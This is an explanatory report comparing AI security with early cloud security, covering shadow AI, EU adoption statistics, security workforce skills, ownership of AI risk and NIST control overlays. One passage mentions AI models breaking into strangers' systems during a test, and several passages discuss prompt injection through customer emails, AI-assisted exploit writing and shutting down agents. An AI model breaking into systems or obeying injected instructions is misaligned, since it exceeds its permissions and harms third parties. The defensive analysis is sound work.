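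Chuvakin finds the same lack of purpose in AI adoption today as in cloud adoption around 2012. Many companies moved old programs to the cloud without redesigning them, a practice known as "lift and shift". He compares this to companies today that "just add a chatbot" without first sorting out who may see which data.

AI security skills are scarce, as cloud security skills were. According to Wiz, few people worked on cloud security full time in the cloud's first decade, and careers in it developed only as the cloud became more complex and more important. Wilson had years of security experience by 2013, but his slide about that year is titled "I learn I don't know anything". "AI security engineer" is already a job title, so specialisation seems to be happening sooner than it did with cloud.

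These similarities concern how organisations behave when a technology is new, cheap and popular. They would probably hold for almost any such technology, and Chuvakin concedes that people could say the same of earlier changes in computing. The cloud is therefore a good source of advice about managing projects, but a security team can learn much less from it about whether its controls will work on a language model.

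Chuvakin works for Google, which owns Wiz and sells both cloud services and AI. Hashimoto built tools for companies moving to the cloud. Both make this comparison knowing the history well, but they also have reason to see AI adoption as a continuation of cloud adoption, which turned out well for their industry.

### Shadow AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that people use inside an organisation without its approval or knowledge. An employee of the retailer might paste a complaint containing a customer's name and address into a free chatbot and ask for a polite reply. The security team cannot protect that data because it doesn't know the data has left.

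Companies have dealt with unapproved phones, online software and cloud accounts before. In *Shadow AI Strikes Back*, a post on a Google security forum, MKaganovich (2025) thinks that some of the old methods still work, but that AI spreads much faster and is much easier to start using. Opening an unapproved cloud account took someone who could run a server. If the retailer has 200 employees, including five programmers, perhaps five people could have done that in 2012, while all 200 can use a chatbot now.

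Shadow AI has also changed since 2023, when the worry was consumer chatbots. MKaganovich describes employees, and sometimes entire departments, who use professional AI products without the review their company requires, usually because they find the official process too slow. Some team leaders encourage it because they think the benefits outweigh the risks. Rules that nobody enforces or explains make matters worse, because managers believe they have control when they don't.

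Some of the results have little to do with attackers. Different teams pay for tools that do the same job. Data that the company had kept separate may end up in one model, where people who shouldn't have access to it can ask about it. Some online services train their models on what users type unless they opt out. A company that finds customer records in an unapproved cloud folder can delete the folder, but if a provider has already trained a model on the records, deleting the originals doesn't remove their effect on the model.

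Unapproved AI is harder to find than unapproved cloud servers were, because a rented server usually produced a bill eventually and a free chatbot doesn't. A supplier can also add an AI feature to software the company has already approved. No employee has broken a rule in that case, but the security team may not know that a model is processing customers' emails.

MKaganovich advises against bans and calls the complete absence of shadow AI "a fantasy". The post recommends an approved set of tools, a quick review for new ones, an exception process for urgent cases, and a short list of information that nobody may enter, such as customer data and program code. The advice is based on what Google hears from its customers and includes no figures, and Google sells tools that a company might approve. It is still reasonable, because an employee who wants a faster way to answer complaints will probably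 find one whether or not the company provides it.

### How fast companies have adopted each technology

Chuvakin and MKaganovich say AI is spreading much faster than the cloud did. Official statistics support this for the last few years, though the difference is smaller than they suggest. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, surveys businesses with at least ten employees about both technologies.

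| Share of EU businesses | First year of the series | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for cloud services | 17.8% (2014) | 45.3% | No figure | 52.7% |
| Using AI | 7.7% (2021) | 8.1% | 13.5% | 20.0% |

The cloud figures come from EUbusiness' *53pct of EU enterprises used paid cloud services in 2025* and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026), and the AI figures from The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025).

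Over the full length of each series, cloud and AI adoption grew at almost the same rate. Cloud adoption rose 34.9 percentage points in 11 years, or 3.2 a year, and AI adoption rose 12.3 points in four years, or 3.1 a year. The rates differed only after 2023, when AI adoption rose 6.0 points a year over the next two years, compared with 3.7 for the cloud.

By this measure, AI in 2025 was slightly ahead of the cloud in 2014, so the comparison with the early 2010s is roughly right about the number of businesses. But the cloud took eight years from the launch of Amazon's storage service to reach that level, while AI reached it three years after ChatGPT, with a head start from older kinds of AI that businesses were already using in 2021.

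AI adoption appears to have sped up again in some countries in 2026. In Germany, the share of businesses using AI rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, it rose by 17 points to 55%, still below the 85% of businesses that used the cloud, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In Latvia, by contrast, AI and cloud use grew by nearly the same number of points. AI use rose by 6.3 points to 18.5% and cloud use by 6.1 points to 50.1%, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

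The two series count different things, and neither measures how much a business depends on the technology. A business counts as a cloud user if it pays for any cloud service, and 85% of those users rent their email system. Only 28% of them rent computing power to run their own software, which is closer to what people mean by the cloud in 2012. Since 52.7% of EU businesses are cloud users, that 28% is about 15% of all EU businesses, a smaller share than now uses AI.

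The AI series is just as broad. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) lists analysing written language as the most common use, at 12% of businesses. A company that sorts its post with a text-analysis tool counts the same as one whose agent issues refunds. Respondents can also report only the AI use they know about, so shadow AI is probably missing from the figures.

Large businesses are more likely than smaller ones to use both AI and the cloud. In 2025, 55% of large EU businesses used AI, compared with 19% of small and medium-sized ones. For the cloud, the shares were 85% and 52%. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports an OECD forecast that smaller firms will narrow the gap in cloud use by 2030 but not the gap in AI use. Early adopters of AI are therefore disproportionately businesses that can afford a security team.

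The difference in speed between AI and cloud adoption is larger when measured by revenue than by number of users. AWS passed $10 billion in annual revenue in 2016, ten years after it started, and Wiz says AI infrastructure companies already earn more than the cloud providers did after their first decade. Eurostat's survey counts each business once, however much it spends.

Chuvakin goes further and says that generative AI is spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but he gives no figures. Individuals have adopted it quickly. Eurostat found that 35% of people in the EU who had recently been online used generative AI tools in 2025, and 16% used them for work. But the comparison favors AI, because the first users of personal computers had to buy an expensive machine and the first internet users needed a computer and a connection. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 already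 had both. For security, this ease of access matters more than whether AI spread faster than earlier technologies, because a company can't rely on a slow purchase to give it time to prepare.

### Controls that arrive after use

Wiz overstates how mature cloud security was when companies came to depend on it. It claims that the cloud spent a decade building its security foundations before companies moved important systems to it, while AI is entering every system before its foundations exist. But companies had used Amazon's storage for more than seven years before they got an audit log, and by then Code Spaces had already put its entire business, backups included, into one account.

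A company that installs an AI support assistant today can give it a separate identity, limited permissions, a private network and a log on its first day, because the cloud industry has already built these things. In that respect, the company is much better off than an Amazon cloud customer was in 2010, but it lacks controls over the model's own behaviour.

There is some evidence that companies don't use even the simple controls they have. The Finnish version of the same survey, Statistics Finland's *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), reports that only 27% of businesses had written down instructions or practices for using AI. Even if all of them were among the 55% that used AI, 28% of all Finnish businesses, or just over half of AI users, had no written rules. Use was clearly more common than documentation in every industry and size of business. Writing down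 who may use AI and for what needs no new technology, though a written rule doesn't prove good practice and a business can behave sensibly without one.

Late controls are therefore more a similarity between AI and the early cloud than a difference. How late they arrive will depend partly on whether anyone knows how to build them.

### Behaviour that nobody can fully specify

Hashimoto wrote in about 2023 that AI's main practical weakness was that it was hard to trust at scale, and called this "a tractable problem". As evidence, he listed features that Amazon's servers originally lacked, such as a permanent internet address, disks that kept their data, and private networks. Amazon added all of these within a few years.

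But engineers already knew how to build everything on that list, because ordinary data centres had it. Amazon's task was to offer the same things to millions of customers at once. No earlier system could read any email a stranger might write and always respond as its owner would want, so there is no known design to copy. Models have improved enormously since 2023 and may keep improving, but the cloud's history is weak evidence of how far.

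Public storage shows the difference. A file is public if somebody without a login can open it, so AWS could write a program that checked every folder, warn the owners, and eventually block public access by default. AWS could not have built a similar setting to block unreasonable refunds, because "unreasonable" has no exact definition. If the retailer's policy allows refunds for goods that were "damaged on arrival", and a customer writes that her coat smelled of smoke, reasonable employees might disagree about whether that is damage. The company can add a sentence about smells, but other customers will raise cases it doesn't cover.

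Some of an agent's actions can be defined exactly, however, and conventional code can control whether the assistant can delete orders, pay without approval or look up an address. Suppliers could sell agents with these permissions switched off until the customer turns them on. AWS took 17 years to apply the equivalent default to all new storage, so the retailer shouldn't wait for a supplier to do it.

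### What a provider can promise

A cloud provider's central promise is isolation, which means keeping one customer's programs and data separate from another's, even on the same machine. Providers have sometimes broken that promise. Wiz recalls a series of flaws, found by its own researchers and others from 2021 onwards, that let one customer reach another's data. Wilson describes how attackers based in China obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys in 2023 and used it to read email at about 25 organisations. But these were clearly failures, and Microsoft could make the stolen key useless by cancelling it.

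A model provider can make the same promise about the retailer's data. It can also promise to train the model carefully, test it, publish the results and give notice of changes. But it cannot honestly promise that the model will never request an improper refund, even if it agrees to pay for any that occur.

The difference matters when something goes wrong. After the Capital One breach, Amazon could say that its infrastructure had worked as designed. Because the design was written down, even people who criticised it could check that claim. If the assistant pays a fraudster, its provider has no comparable document specifying how the model should have handled that email. Chen, Paxson and Katz's call for mutual auditing applies even more strongly here, because no auditor can yet confirm that a model has no harmful tendencies.

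In another respect, the retailer has to trust its provider less than Schneier thought cloud customers had to. He argued that a company could not put its own protections around an outsourced system. A rented model only returns text, and the retailer's own software decides what to do with it, so the retailer can check every refund before paying it. His warning still holds for the emails, because once the retailer has sent a customer's address to the provider, it has to trust the provider with that address.

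### Models that change underneath their users

Cloud services changed constantly too. By Wiz's count, AWS had more than 1,000 commands that programs could use in October 2014, 2,600 at the end of 2016 and 10,000 by late 2021. Security teams had a lot to learn, but a new command doesn't usually change what the old ones do, so a company could ignore most of the additions until it wanted to use them.

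When a provider replaces a model, all of the model's behavior may change at once, even though the retailer hasn't changed its own software. The change is often an improvement. For example, Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted prompt injection far more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash did. But a model that resists attacks more often won't necessarily answer questions about product returns any better.

An average can hide such a change. Suppose the retailer keeps 300 old emails with the correct response to each. The old and new models each get six wrong, an error rate of 2%. The old model's mistakes were all unnecessary questions to customers, which lost the retailer a little goodwill, while the new model's are all promises of refunds that the policy doesn't allow. The retailer would see this difference only by reading the 12 wrong answers.

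The retailer could ask the provider to keep the old version available for a month after each release. It could then run the saved emails through both versions and compare the results before switching. This resembles pinning a software package, except that the file stays on the provider's computers. When the provider finally retires the old version, the retailer has to move even if it dislikes the results. Early cloud customers faced sudden changes in price and terms, as Schneier warned, but the machines they rented still ran their programs as written.

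### Attackers who use the same technology

The cloud helped attackers as well as their victims. From about 2018, according to Wilson, criminals who found a company's cloud credentials would rent powerful servers in its name, use them to mine cryptocurrency and leave the company with the bill. This gave them computing power, but they still had to know how to use it.

AI can supply some of the knowledge an attack requires. An attacker can study a supplier's patch to work out what flaw it fixes, then attack customers who haven't installed it. Wiz describes a case from April 2025 in which someone used AI to do this for a flaw that would normally require a deep understanding of Erlang, an unusual programming language. By late December, AI could produce a working demonstration of an attack on another flaw, known as Mongobleed, in ten minutes. Wiz's researchers also designed a hacking puzzle that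 they feared nobody would solve, but someone solved it within minutes by giving an AI agent a one-sentence instruction.

This differs from the early cloud, but it is a poor argument for or against adopting AI, because the retailer's website faces faster attacks whether or not the company has a support assistant. Defenders can also use the same tools to find flaws in their own code and patch them sooner.

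Quick patching becomes more urgent if attackers need only ten minutes to exploit a published patch. A retailer that waits a week before installing new software packages should still install security fixes for its website the same day, after checking that they really come from the supplier.

### Harm to people outside the company

Cloud adoption, like AI adoption, could harm people outside the companies that chose it. The people whose data was stolen from Capital One had not chosen AWS, and most of them probably didn't know where the bank kept their records. When Code Spaces closed, its customers risked losing their code.

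But AI and cloud computing can harm people in different ways. Capital One could harm only people whose data it held, and only if an intruder got in or the bank lost the data. The retailer's fraud detector can wrongly hold a new customer's order even when no data has been stolen or lost. An agent can also harm people who have never dealt with the company that runs it, as Anthropic's models did when they broke into strangers' systems during a test.

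The victims are also less likely to find out. After a data breach, a bank can work out which records the thief copied and notify the people affected. Capital One notified its customers, and the OCC counted this in its favour. A newcomer whose order is delayed sees only her own order, so she can't tell that the detector holds newcomers' orders six times as often as other people's. The retailer won't know either unless it compares the groups. A company that prepares for AI by studying its cloud breaches will be ready to notify people about stolen data, but that experience gives it no reason to make this comparison.

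## What security staff know and what they must learn

Suppose the retailer's security engineers have spent years on networks, passwords and software flaws but have never trained a model. They could still do much of the work of governing the support assistant.

| Task | Can an experienced security engineer do it? | What the engineer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Map data flows | Mostly, now | Knowledge of which data may later train a model |
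| Set permissions | Yes, now | Nothing essential |
| Test the model | After some training | Practice with attacks that work only some of the time, and a specialist's help to automate them |
| Read evaluation results | The arithmetic, after brief training | A specialist's sense of whether the test fits the use |
| Trace training data | No | Records that only data engineers or the provider have |
| Judge harm to users | No | Knowledge of customers, law and error rates by group |
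| Decide to switch the system off | Can carry it out now, but should not decide alone | Authority over customer service |

The evidence for these ratings is indirect. Most of it comes from interviews in which people describe their work, not from tests of how well they do it.

### Mapping data flows and setting permissions

An engineer who can trace a customer's address through a website can also trace it through an AI assistant. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. When the interviewers raised data leaks through language models, participants proposed measures they already used, such as a separate server for each customer. One security chief called hosting a model privately "daily business". Almost all participants thought running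 models on their own computers would deal with the risk, but 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models.

An engineer's map could still omit the arrow from the support mailbox to next year's training data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that threat models for agents are incomplete if the people writing them lack either machine learning or security expertise. For a system as simple as the retailer's, the engineer could probably find the missing arrow by talking briefly with whoever plans to fine-tune the model.

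Security engineers already know how to manage permissions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, supports putting controls around the model instead of trusting it. The researchers draw their principles from decades of work on computer systems security and discuss how those principles could have prevented 11 real attacks on agents.

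Developers of AI agents already borrow methods from security. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers of AI agents. Nine described access controls, such as giving an agent only the data permissions of the person using it. One team made sure its agent never used a confidential sales database and a web search tool together.

Security staff may know how to set permissions without having set them for AI tools. One security tester told Thurner and colleagues about finding a misconfigured Copilot assistant that revealed every employee's salary. Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* describes a survey of over 300 security professionals, who most often protected AI with general-purpose tools they already had. The credentials that agents use were among the respondents' most common worries, but also among the assets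 least likely to have a dedicated control.

### Testing the model and reading the results

Many security departments already have a red team that attacks their own systems. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that testing AI is a specialised form of this work. It cites a review of published exercises, which found that AI red teams always attacked an AI component but did not report the scanning and vulnerability analysis that conventional testers do. A conventional team that added an AI specialist could test both an AI assistant's model and the server it runs on. The paper bases this position on argument rather than on a trial comparing the two kinds of team.

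Security staff know more about attacks on models than they used to. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) studied 28 organisations and found that many security analysts expected popular machine learning libraries to be secure against manipulated inputs already. Thurner and colleagues deliberately left prompt injection and data poisoning off the list of risks they presented, but many participants raised them anyway. The retailer's engineers would still need practice with attacks that fail 99 times and then succeed, and building an automated attacker that learns from its failures would take a specialist.

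Hiring an agent developer may not meet the need for that specialist. Many of the IBM developers had added checks on their agents' actions, sometimes using a second model to judge them, but Lee and colleagues found that the developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked.

Security staff need some statistics to interpret an AI tool's results. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommends judging AI tools by precision and recall, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges*. Precision is the share of a tool's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of bad cases that it catches.

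Suppose a supplier offers the retailer a tool that flags fraudulent refund requests. In a test on 1,000 requests, 20 are fraudulent. The tool flags 18 of those and 40 honest ones.

- Recall is 18 / 20 = 90%.
- Precision is 18 / 58, or about 31%, so more than two alarms in three are false.
- Accuracy, the share of all requests it classifies correctly, is (18 + 940) / 1,000 = 95.8%.

A tool that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate, because 980 of the 1,000 requests are honest. An engineer who sees only the accuracy would therefore rank this useless tool above a useful one. Security analysts will probably learn this quickly, since they already spend much of their day on false alarms.

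It is harder to tell whether a test resembles the system's real use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most testing covers only English. If the retailer starts selling in Poland, 90% recall on English emails is weak evidence about recall on Polish ones. Other mismatches are much less obvious, and someone who has designed evaluations is more likely to notice them.

### Tracing training data

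If the retailer fine-tunes a model on its own emails, it can record which emails it used and who reviewed them. Only the provider knows what data the rented model was trained on before that. An engineer interviewed by Thurner and colleagues worried that a model might overlook rare attacks, but felt unable to act because the provider was responsible for the training data. A manager said security operations centres also lack the machine learning expertise to fine-tune models themselves.

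A data scientist may not be the right specialist either. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers. Several data scientists didn't know how their colleagues had gathered or processed the data. Others treated data as safe because it came from inside the company or from a client, without knowing whether anyone had checked it. The retailer needs the person who keeps records of the data, and if nobody does, a security engineer can at least insist that someone start.

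### Judging harm to users

Bias was among the risks that least interested the participants in Thurner and colleagues' study. One security chief said that a technical system is not biased unless someone builds the bias in. By that standard, the retailer's fraud detector is unbiased even though it holds newcomers' orders more often, because nobody programmed it to do so. Almost all participants also linked model drift to changes in attackers' methods, but the detector got worse because the retailer opened in new countries.

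The interviews concerned models that help security analysts, and bias may matter less there than in a system that judges customers. The interviewees might take bias more seriously if asked about a system that handles refunds. But they would not learn from their ordinary work to compare error rates between groups of customers.

Developers and AI testers have similar gaps. The IBM developers paid most attention to risks that threatened their product's success and less to wider harms such as job losses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most red team employees have limited knowledge of language, culture, law and ethics.

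The specialist for this task does not need to know much about AI. Someone who has handled complaints for ten years would notice that a reply about a late funeral dress is accurate but unacceptable. The retailer would also need a lawyer for the rules on discrimination and an analyst to compare the groups.

### Switching the assistant off

A security engineer can switch off the assistant in a minute by disabling its identity, but the decision affects the whole business. Suppose the assistant answers 600 emails a day and the three employees on duty can answer 60 each. If the engineer switches the assistant off on a Friday night, 420 emails a day go unanswered, leaving 840 customers waiting by Sunday night.

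Switching off only automatic refunds would be much cheaper. If code normally pays 35 refunds a day and each would take an employee four minutes, staff would need an extra 2 hours 20 minutes a day. Stopping refunds would be enough if the assistant were paying fraudsters, but not if it were sending out home addresses. The retailer could let the engineer on duty stop refunds at any hour, and stop all replies if personal data is leaking. For anything else, the engineer would telephone the head of customer service.

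Few organisations seem to have rehearsed the decision to halt an AI system. In ISACA's 2026 poll, 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system during a security incident. Some of those organisations could no doubt do it quickly, but they wouldn't know that until an incident happened. Writing and rehearsing such procedures is ordinary security work, so this is one of the easier gaps to close.

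### Why machine learning staff left security to others

Early studies found that the people who built models rarely saw protecting them as their job. Only six of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues studied were ready to assign staff to the problem. Some of the others expected their machine learning service providers to deal with it.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark the threats. Many did not clearly distinguish ordinary security threats from attacks on models. When the researchers raised membership inference, which requires only a model's outputs, one participant imagined an intruder logging in to the company's computer. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software package. Four of the 15 thought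 attacks on models were someone else's responsibility, and seven doubted that attackers had the motive or the ability. Participants did not question that conventional threats, such as stolen passwords, were real.

The participants had a broader view than academic researchers in one respect. Many described a whole workflow, sometimes with several models in a row, while researchers usually studied one model in isolation.

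Mink and colleagues then looked for the causes. Nearly half of their 21 participants had not known about attacks on models, and all but one had never implemented a defence. Their employers' security courses covered passwords and phishing. Their teams had little contact with the security department, which one participant described as living in a different world. Nobody had assigned the work of defending models, deadlines were short, and some participants assumed that "the security guys" were doing it.

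Such assumptions left vulnerabilities. An attacker can often construct adversarial examples without access to a company's internal systems. One participant believed that attackers would need such access to use them, even though the participant's company let outsiders send inputs to its models.

The later IBM interviews suggest that developers' awareness of risks has improved more than their sense of responsibility for them. They readily named attacks on their agents' tools and data, but 15 of the 35 described limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to fall outside their role. One said "I'm the tech guy" and left regulation to the organisation. All these studies are small. Mink and colleagues recruited freelancers through a website, while all of Lee and colleagues' participants worked for one large company, so the difference between the groups may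 reflect their employers as much as the passage of time.

### What the workforce surveys measure

Larger surveys give current figures, but most of their sponsors sell ways to close the gaps the surveys report. Loukides (2026) reports the O'Reilly survey in *The State of AI Security*, and its figures appear in Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). The consulting firm PwC published its figures in *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026).

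| Sponsor | Respondents | Finding | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries, May to July 2026 | 50% of security leaders named attacks on AI systems among their biggest gaps in preparedness | Consulting and other services |
| ISACA | More than 3,400 people in audit, security, privacy and related jobs, 2026 | 12% had a documented and regularly tested shutdown process | Certifications |
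| SANS | 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders, 2026 | 73% said AI had changed their training requirements, up from 51% a year earlier | Training and certifications |
| O'Reilly | 209 security professionals, September 2026 | 7% said they had no skills gap | Training |

None of these figures measures competence. Suppose two engineers have the same skills, and one spends a week trying to break the support assistant. That engineer learns how much they don't know and reports a skills gap, while the other reports none. A good course could therefore increase the number of people who say they need training. Answers can also be inconsistent. In the SANS survey, half of the leaders said they had a formal AI governance programme, 44% said they were in the early stages of writing a policy, and some said both.

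Several of the survey questions are also about using AI for security work. In the O'Reilly survey, respondents most often wanted to get more out of the AI tools they already had. In PwC's survey, 44% of CISOs named skills in overseeing AI as a top barrier to giving agents more autonomy in defending the company. Learning to sort alerts with a chatbot does not teach an engineer how to test a customer service agent.

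Reported shortages can also last a long time. Help Net Security's *CISSP and CompTIA Security+ lead as most desired security credentials* describes an earlier O'Reilly survey in which more people reported a shortage of cloud security skills (38.9%) than of AI security skills (33.9%), although the cloud was two decades old.

Respondents' worries may be more informative than their views of their own skills. In the September survey, 49% named data leaking through commercial AI tools as a main concern, and the same share named employees who trust unchecked AI output. Only 11% named prompt injection, a share Loukides considers too low. The top worry about agents was excessive permissions or no obvious owner. Experienced engineers can fix the permissions themselves, but they need management to appoint an owner.

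### Who owns AI risk

PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who was accountable for AI governance and risk management. The most common answer was the technology function (29%), followed by a dedicated AI leader or team (26%) and the CISO or security function (17%). A third said they had appointed someone to a dedicated AI role, such as chief AI officer, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

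Zeltser's respondents more often said that the CISO or central security leadership had the main responsibility, though still at fewer than half of their organisations. One in eight said that several leaders shared accountability and none had the main responsibility, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't decided. The difference from PwC's 17% is probably due partly to the question, since Zeltser asked about AI *security* decisions. A CISO can decide who may use the assistant's refund tool without setting the refund policy. The difference may also reflect who answered, because all of Zeltser's respondents worked in security.

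Organisations that hadn't settled who was accountable were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Few organisations were in the first group, and the lack of an accountable owner may not be the cause. A company that has barely started using AI might have neither an owner nor much to control.

If an organization doesn't decide who is responsible for an agent's mistakes, employees decide for themselves. One IBM developer thought that if an agent worked badly, the office worker using it was to blame, while another objected to firing an employee for an agent's mistake. ISACA recommends involving security, legal, privacy and business teams, with one person coordinating them and making the key decisions. For the support assistant, the head of customer service is a better candidate than the CISO, because most of the decisions concern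 what customers should receive. The CISO should still be able to stop the assistant in an emergency.

### Training security staff, training developers or creating a new role

One advantage of training security staff in machine learning is that they can already do several of the tasks and are used to thinking about attackers. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals in which those with a security background were more likely to worry about attacks on models. The survey found no such link for a machine learning background.

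That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the two results fell just on either side of the usual threshold for accepting a link. A p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if no link exists, and researchers usually accept a link when the p-value is below 0.05. It was 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning. Being worried also doesn't mean that someone is skilled. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a larger survey of 139 practitioners, found that prior knowledge of machine learning security influenced how people perceived threats, which suggests that teaching the subject directly can change what they notice.

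Kakkad and colleagues also built two hacking exercises, including one in which students poison a chatbot's training data. The exercises interested the students, but the researchers didn't test whether the students could later protect a real system.

Some people who teach security staff think the main obstacle is language. Security staff answer for data leaks, legal compliance and their employer's reputation, so talk of misaligned models seems remote from their jobs. On this view, teachers should translate AI risks into terms security staff already use. "The model may be misaligned" could become "a privileged account may take unauthorised actions", and an engineer would know to restrict the account and log what it does.

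Translating harms into security terms works less well when the harms have no security equivalent. If someone describes the fraud detector's treatment of newcomers as an "integrity failure", an engineer will take it seriously but will look for tampering and find none.

Training machine learning staff in security gives the knowledge to the people who make the design decisions. A developer who understands least privilege can leave the delete permission out of the first version. Several participants in Mink and colleagues' study wanted to learn more as soon as they heard that attacks on models existed. The researchers recommend promoting security advocates inside machine learning teams.

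But training doesn't change what a developer's manager rewards. Of the 35 IBM developers, 22 said reducing risks added engineering costs, and 12 said it conflicted with the agent's performance. A developer whose bonus depends on how many emails the assistant answers is badly placed to decide when it should stop. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) proposes reducing the demands on developers with ready-made protections, such as an isolated environment they can add with a simple command. The retailer's programmers then wouldn't need to become experts in prompt injection, though someone would still have to choose the refund limit.

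A separate role would give the work to someone who has time for it and can talk to both teams. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, compares AI security today with computer security in 1997, before the profession had formed. He thinks AI security specialists and other security staff may come to differ as much as cardiologists and radiologists, but says nobody yet knows whether AI security is a new field or an extension of the old one. SANS could sell courses in either case, and his post advertises one of its conferences.

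The most obvious objection to hiring specialists is cost. One of Mink and colleagues' participants, who worked in defence, estimated that proper protection would take three or four very expensive people and millions of dollars a year. A new specialist may also give everyone else a reason to stop thinking about the problem, just as data scientists once left it to the security department.

A retailer with 200 employees can't afford such a team and doesn't need one for a single assistant. It could train one of its security engineers to test the assistant, and hire an outside specialist for a few days before launch and after each major model update. The customer service staff who already read a sample of the assistant's replies each month could report to the head of customer service, who would have the authority to change the prompt or lower the refund limit.

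## How standards bodies extend existing security controls

A company whose only AI security expert is a retrained engineer will probably start from a published list of controls rather than design its own, and its customers or auditors may ask which list it used. The organisations that write these lists have had to decide how much of conventional security to keep for AI.

Most standards bodies have kept nearly all of the existing security controls. In *COSAiS Use Cases*, NIST reasons that many organisations already use its controls and have procedures for checking them, and that AI systems need methods similar to those for any other software.

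### NIST's two projects

NIST is adapting two existing documents. The Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes that an organisation should achieve, without prescribing how. SP 800-53 is more specific. It lists controls, and each organisation picks the ones it needs.

The Cyber AI Profile notes what AI changes about each of the framework's outcomes. For example, one outcome is that everyone knows who is responsible for cybersecurity risk. Megas and colleagues add that a human should be responsible for an AI system's actions. At the retailer, somebody would have to answer for the refunds the support assistant requests.

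Megas and colleagues wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" where they found nothing to add. For 11 of the first 21 outcomes, the entry on securing AI systems contains only that phrase. The share may be lower for technical outcomes, because these 21 concern strategy, roles, policy and oversight, where technology matters least.

NIST's other project is a set of control overlays, which are published documents that adapt a standard list of controls to a particular technology or use. An overlay can select controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, change their wording, fill in their blanks, or add guidance.

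### One control before and after

In January, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, such as the retailer's fraud detector. One of its examples is AC-6, the control for least privilege. The ordinary text of AC-6 below comes from STIG Viewer's copy of the catalogue, *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*.

| Part of AC-6 | Ordinary text | What the outline adds |
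|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access their assigned tasks need | Nothing |
| Guidance on programs | Processes should have no more privilege than the organisation's work needs | The same applies to AI agents and other services |
| Guidance on accounts | Create extra roles and accounts where necessary | Consider separate identities for training a model, running it and monitoring it |
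| Guidance on resources | No list of AI resources | Limit each service account to particular datasets, model files and computers |
| Guidance on changes | No mention of a model's life cycle | Expect the access that people and programs need to change over a model's life |

For the fraud detector, the training program would have read-only access to old orders, and the program that checks new orders would have read-only access to the model's parameters. An intruder who took over the checking program then couldn't corrupt the detector. Any security engineer would recognise this arrangement, and the new guidance mainly identifies which parts of an AI system need it.

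The outline works through 11 controls in this way. NIST left the requirement unchanged and added guidance in all 11. In one control, it also filled in the blank for how often to scan for vulnerabilities, specifying scans when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses according to risk.

NIST assumes that an organisation already has the controls in its "moderate" baseline, a standard selection for systems whose failure would do serious harm. Only five of the 11 examples are in that baseline. The other six were already in NIST's catalogue but would be new to an organisation that had adopted only the baseline. NIST also names 48 further candidates from the same catalogue, ranging from voltage controls for power equipment to output filtering and differential privacy. NIST asked reviewers to suggest controls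 that the catalogue lacks, but the outline mostly extends security by using more of the controls NIST had already written.

The SP 800-53 catalogue contains a control that is close to a defence against prompt injection. It stops specified software from running with more privilege than the person who runs it. SP 800-53 leaves a blank for the software. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, from the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, fills the blank with any software except what the provider has explicitly documented. The control resembles the rule that a model reading a stranger's email should drop to the stranger's privileges, but an engineer has to understand prompt injection to see that the stranger should count as the person running the assistant. The control isn't among the outline's examples or further candidates, which were chosen for predictive AI.

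Some of the outline's guidance would not suit the support assistant. For one control, NIST recommends parsing incoming data for commands, much as security teams identify SQL injection. This can work for a fraud detector that receives amounts and dates, but it can't reliably distinguish a hidden instruction from a complaint written in ordinary English.

To build the overlay, NIST starts with its taxonomy of attacks, matches each attack to controls, sets aside the controls it assumes are in place, and adjusts the rest to a particular use. Because this method starts with attacks, it offers no obvious way to cover harms that don't involve one.

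### Delays and a new name

Neither project is finished. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft of the Cyber AI Profile in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov. In mid-November, NIST's web page for the profile still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

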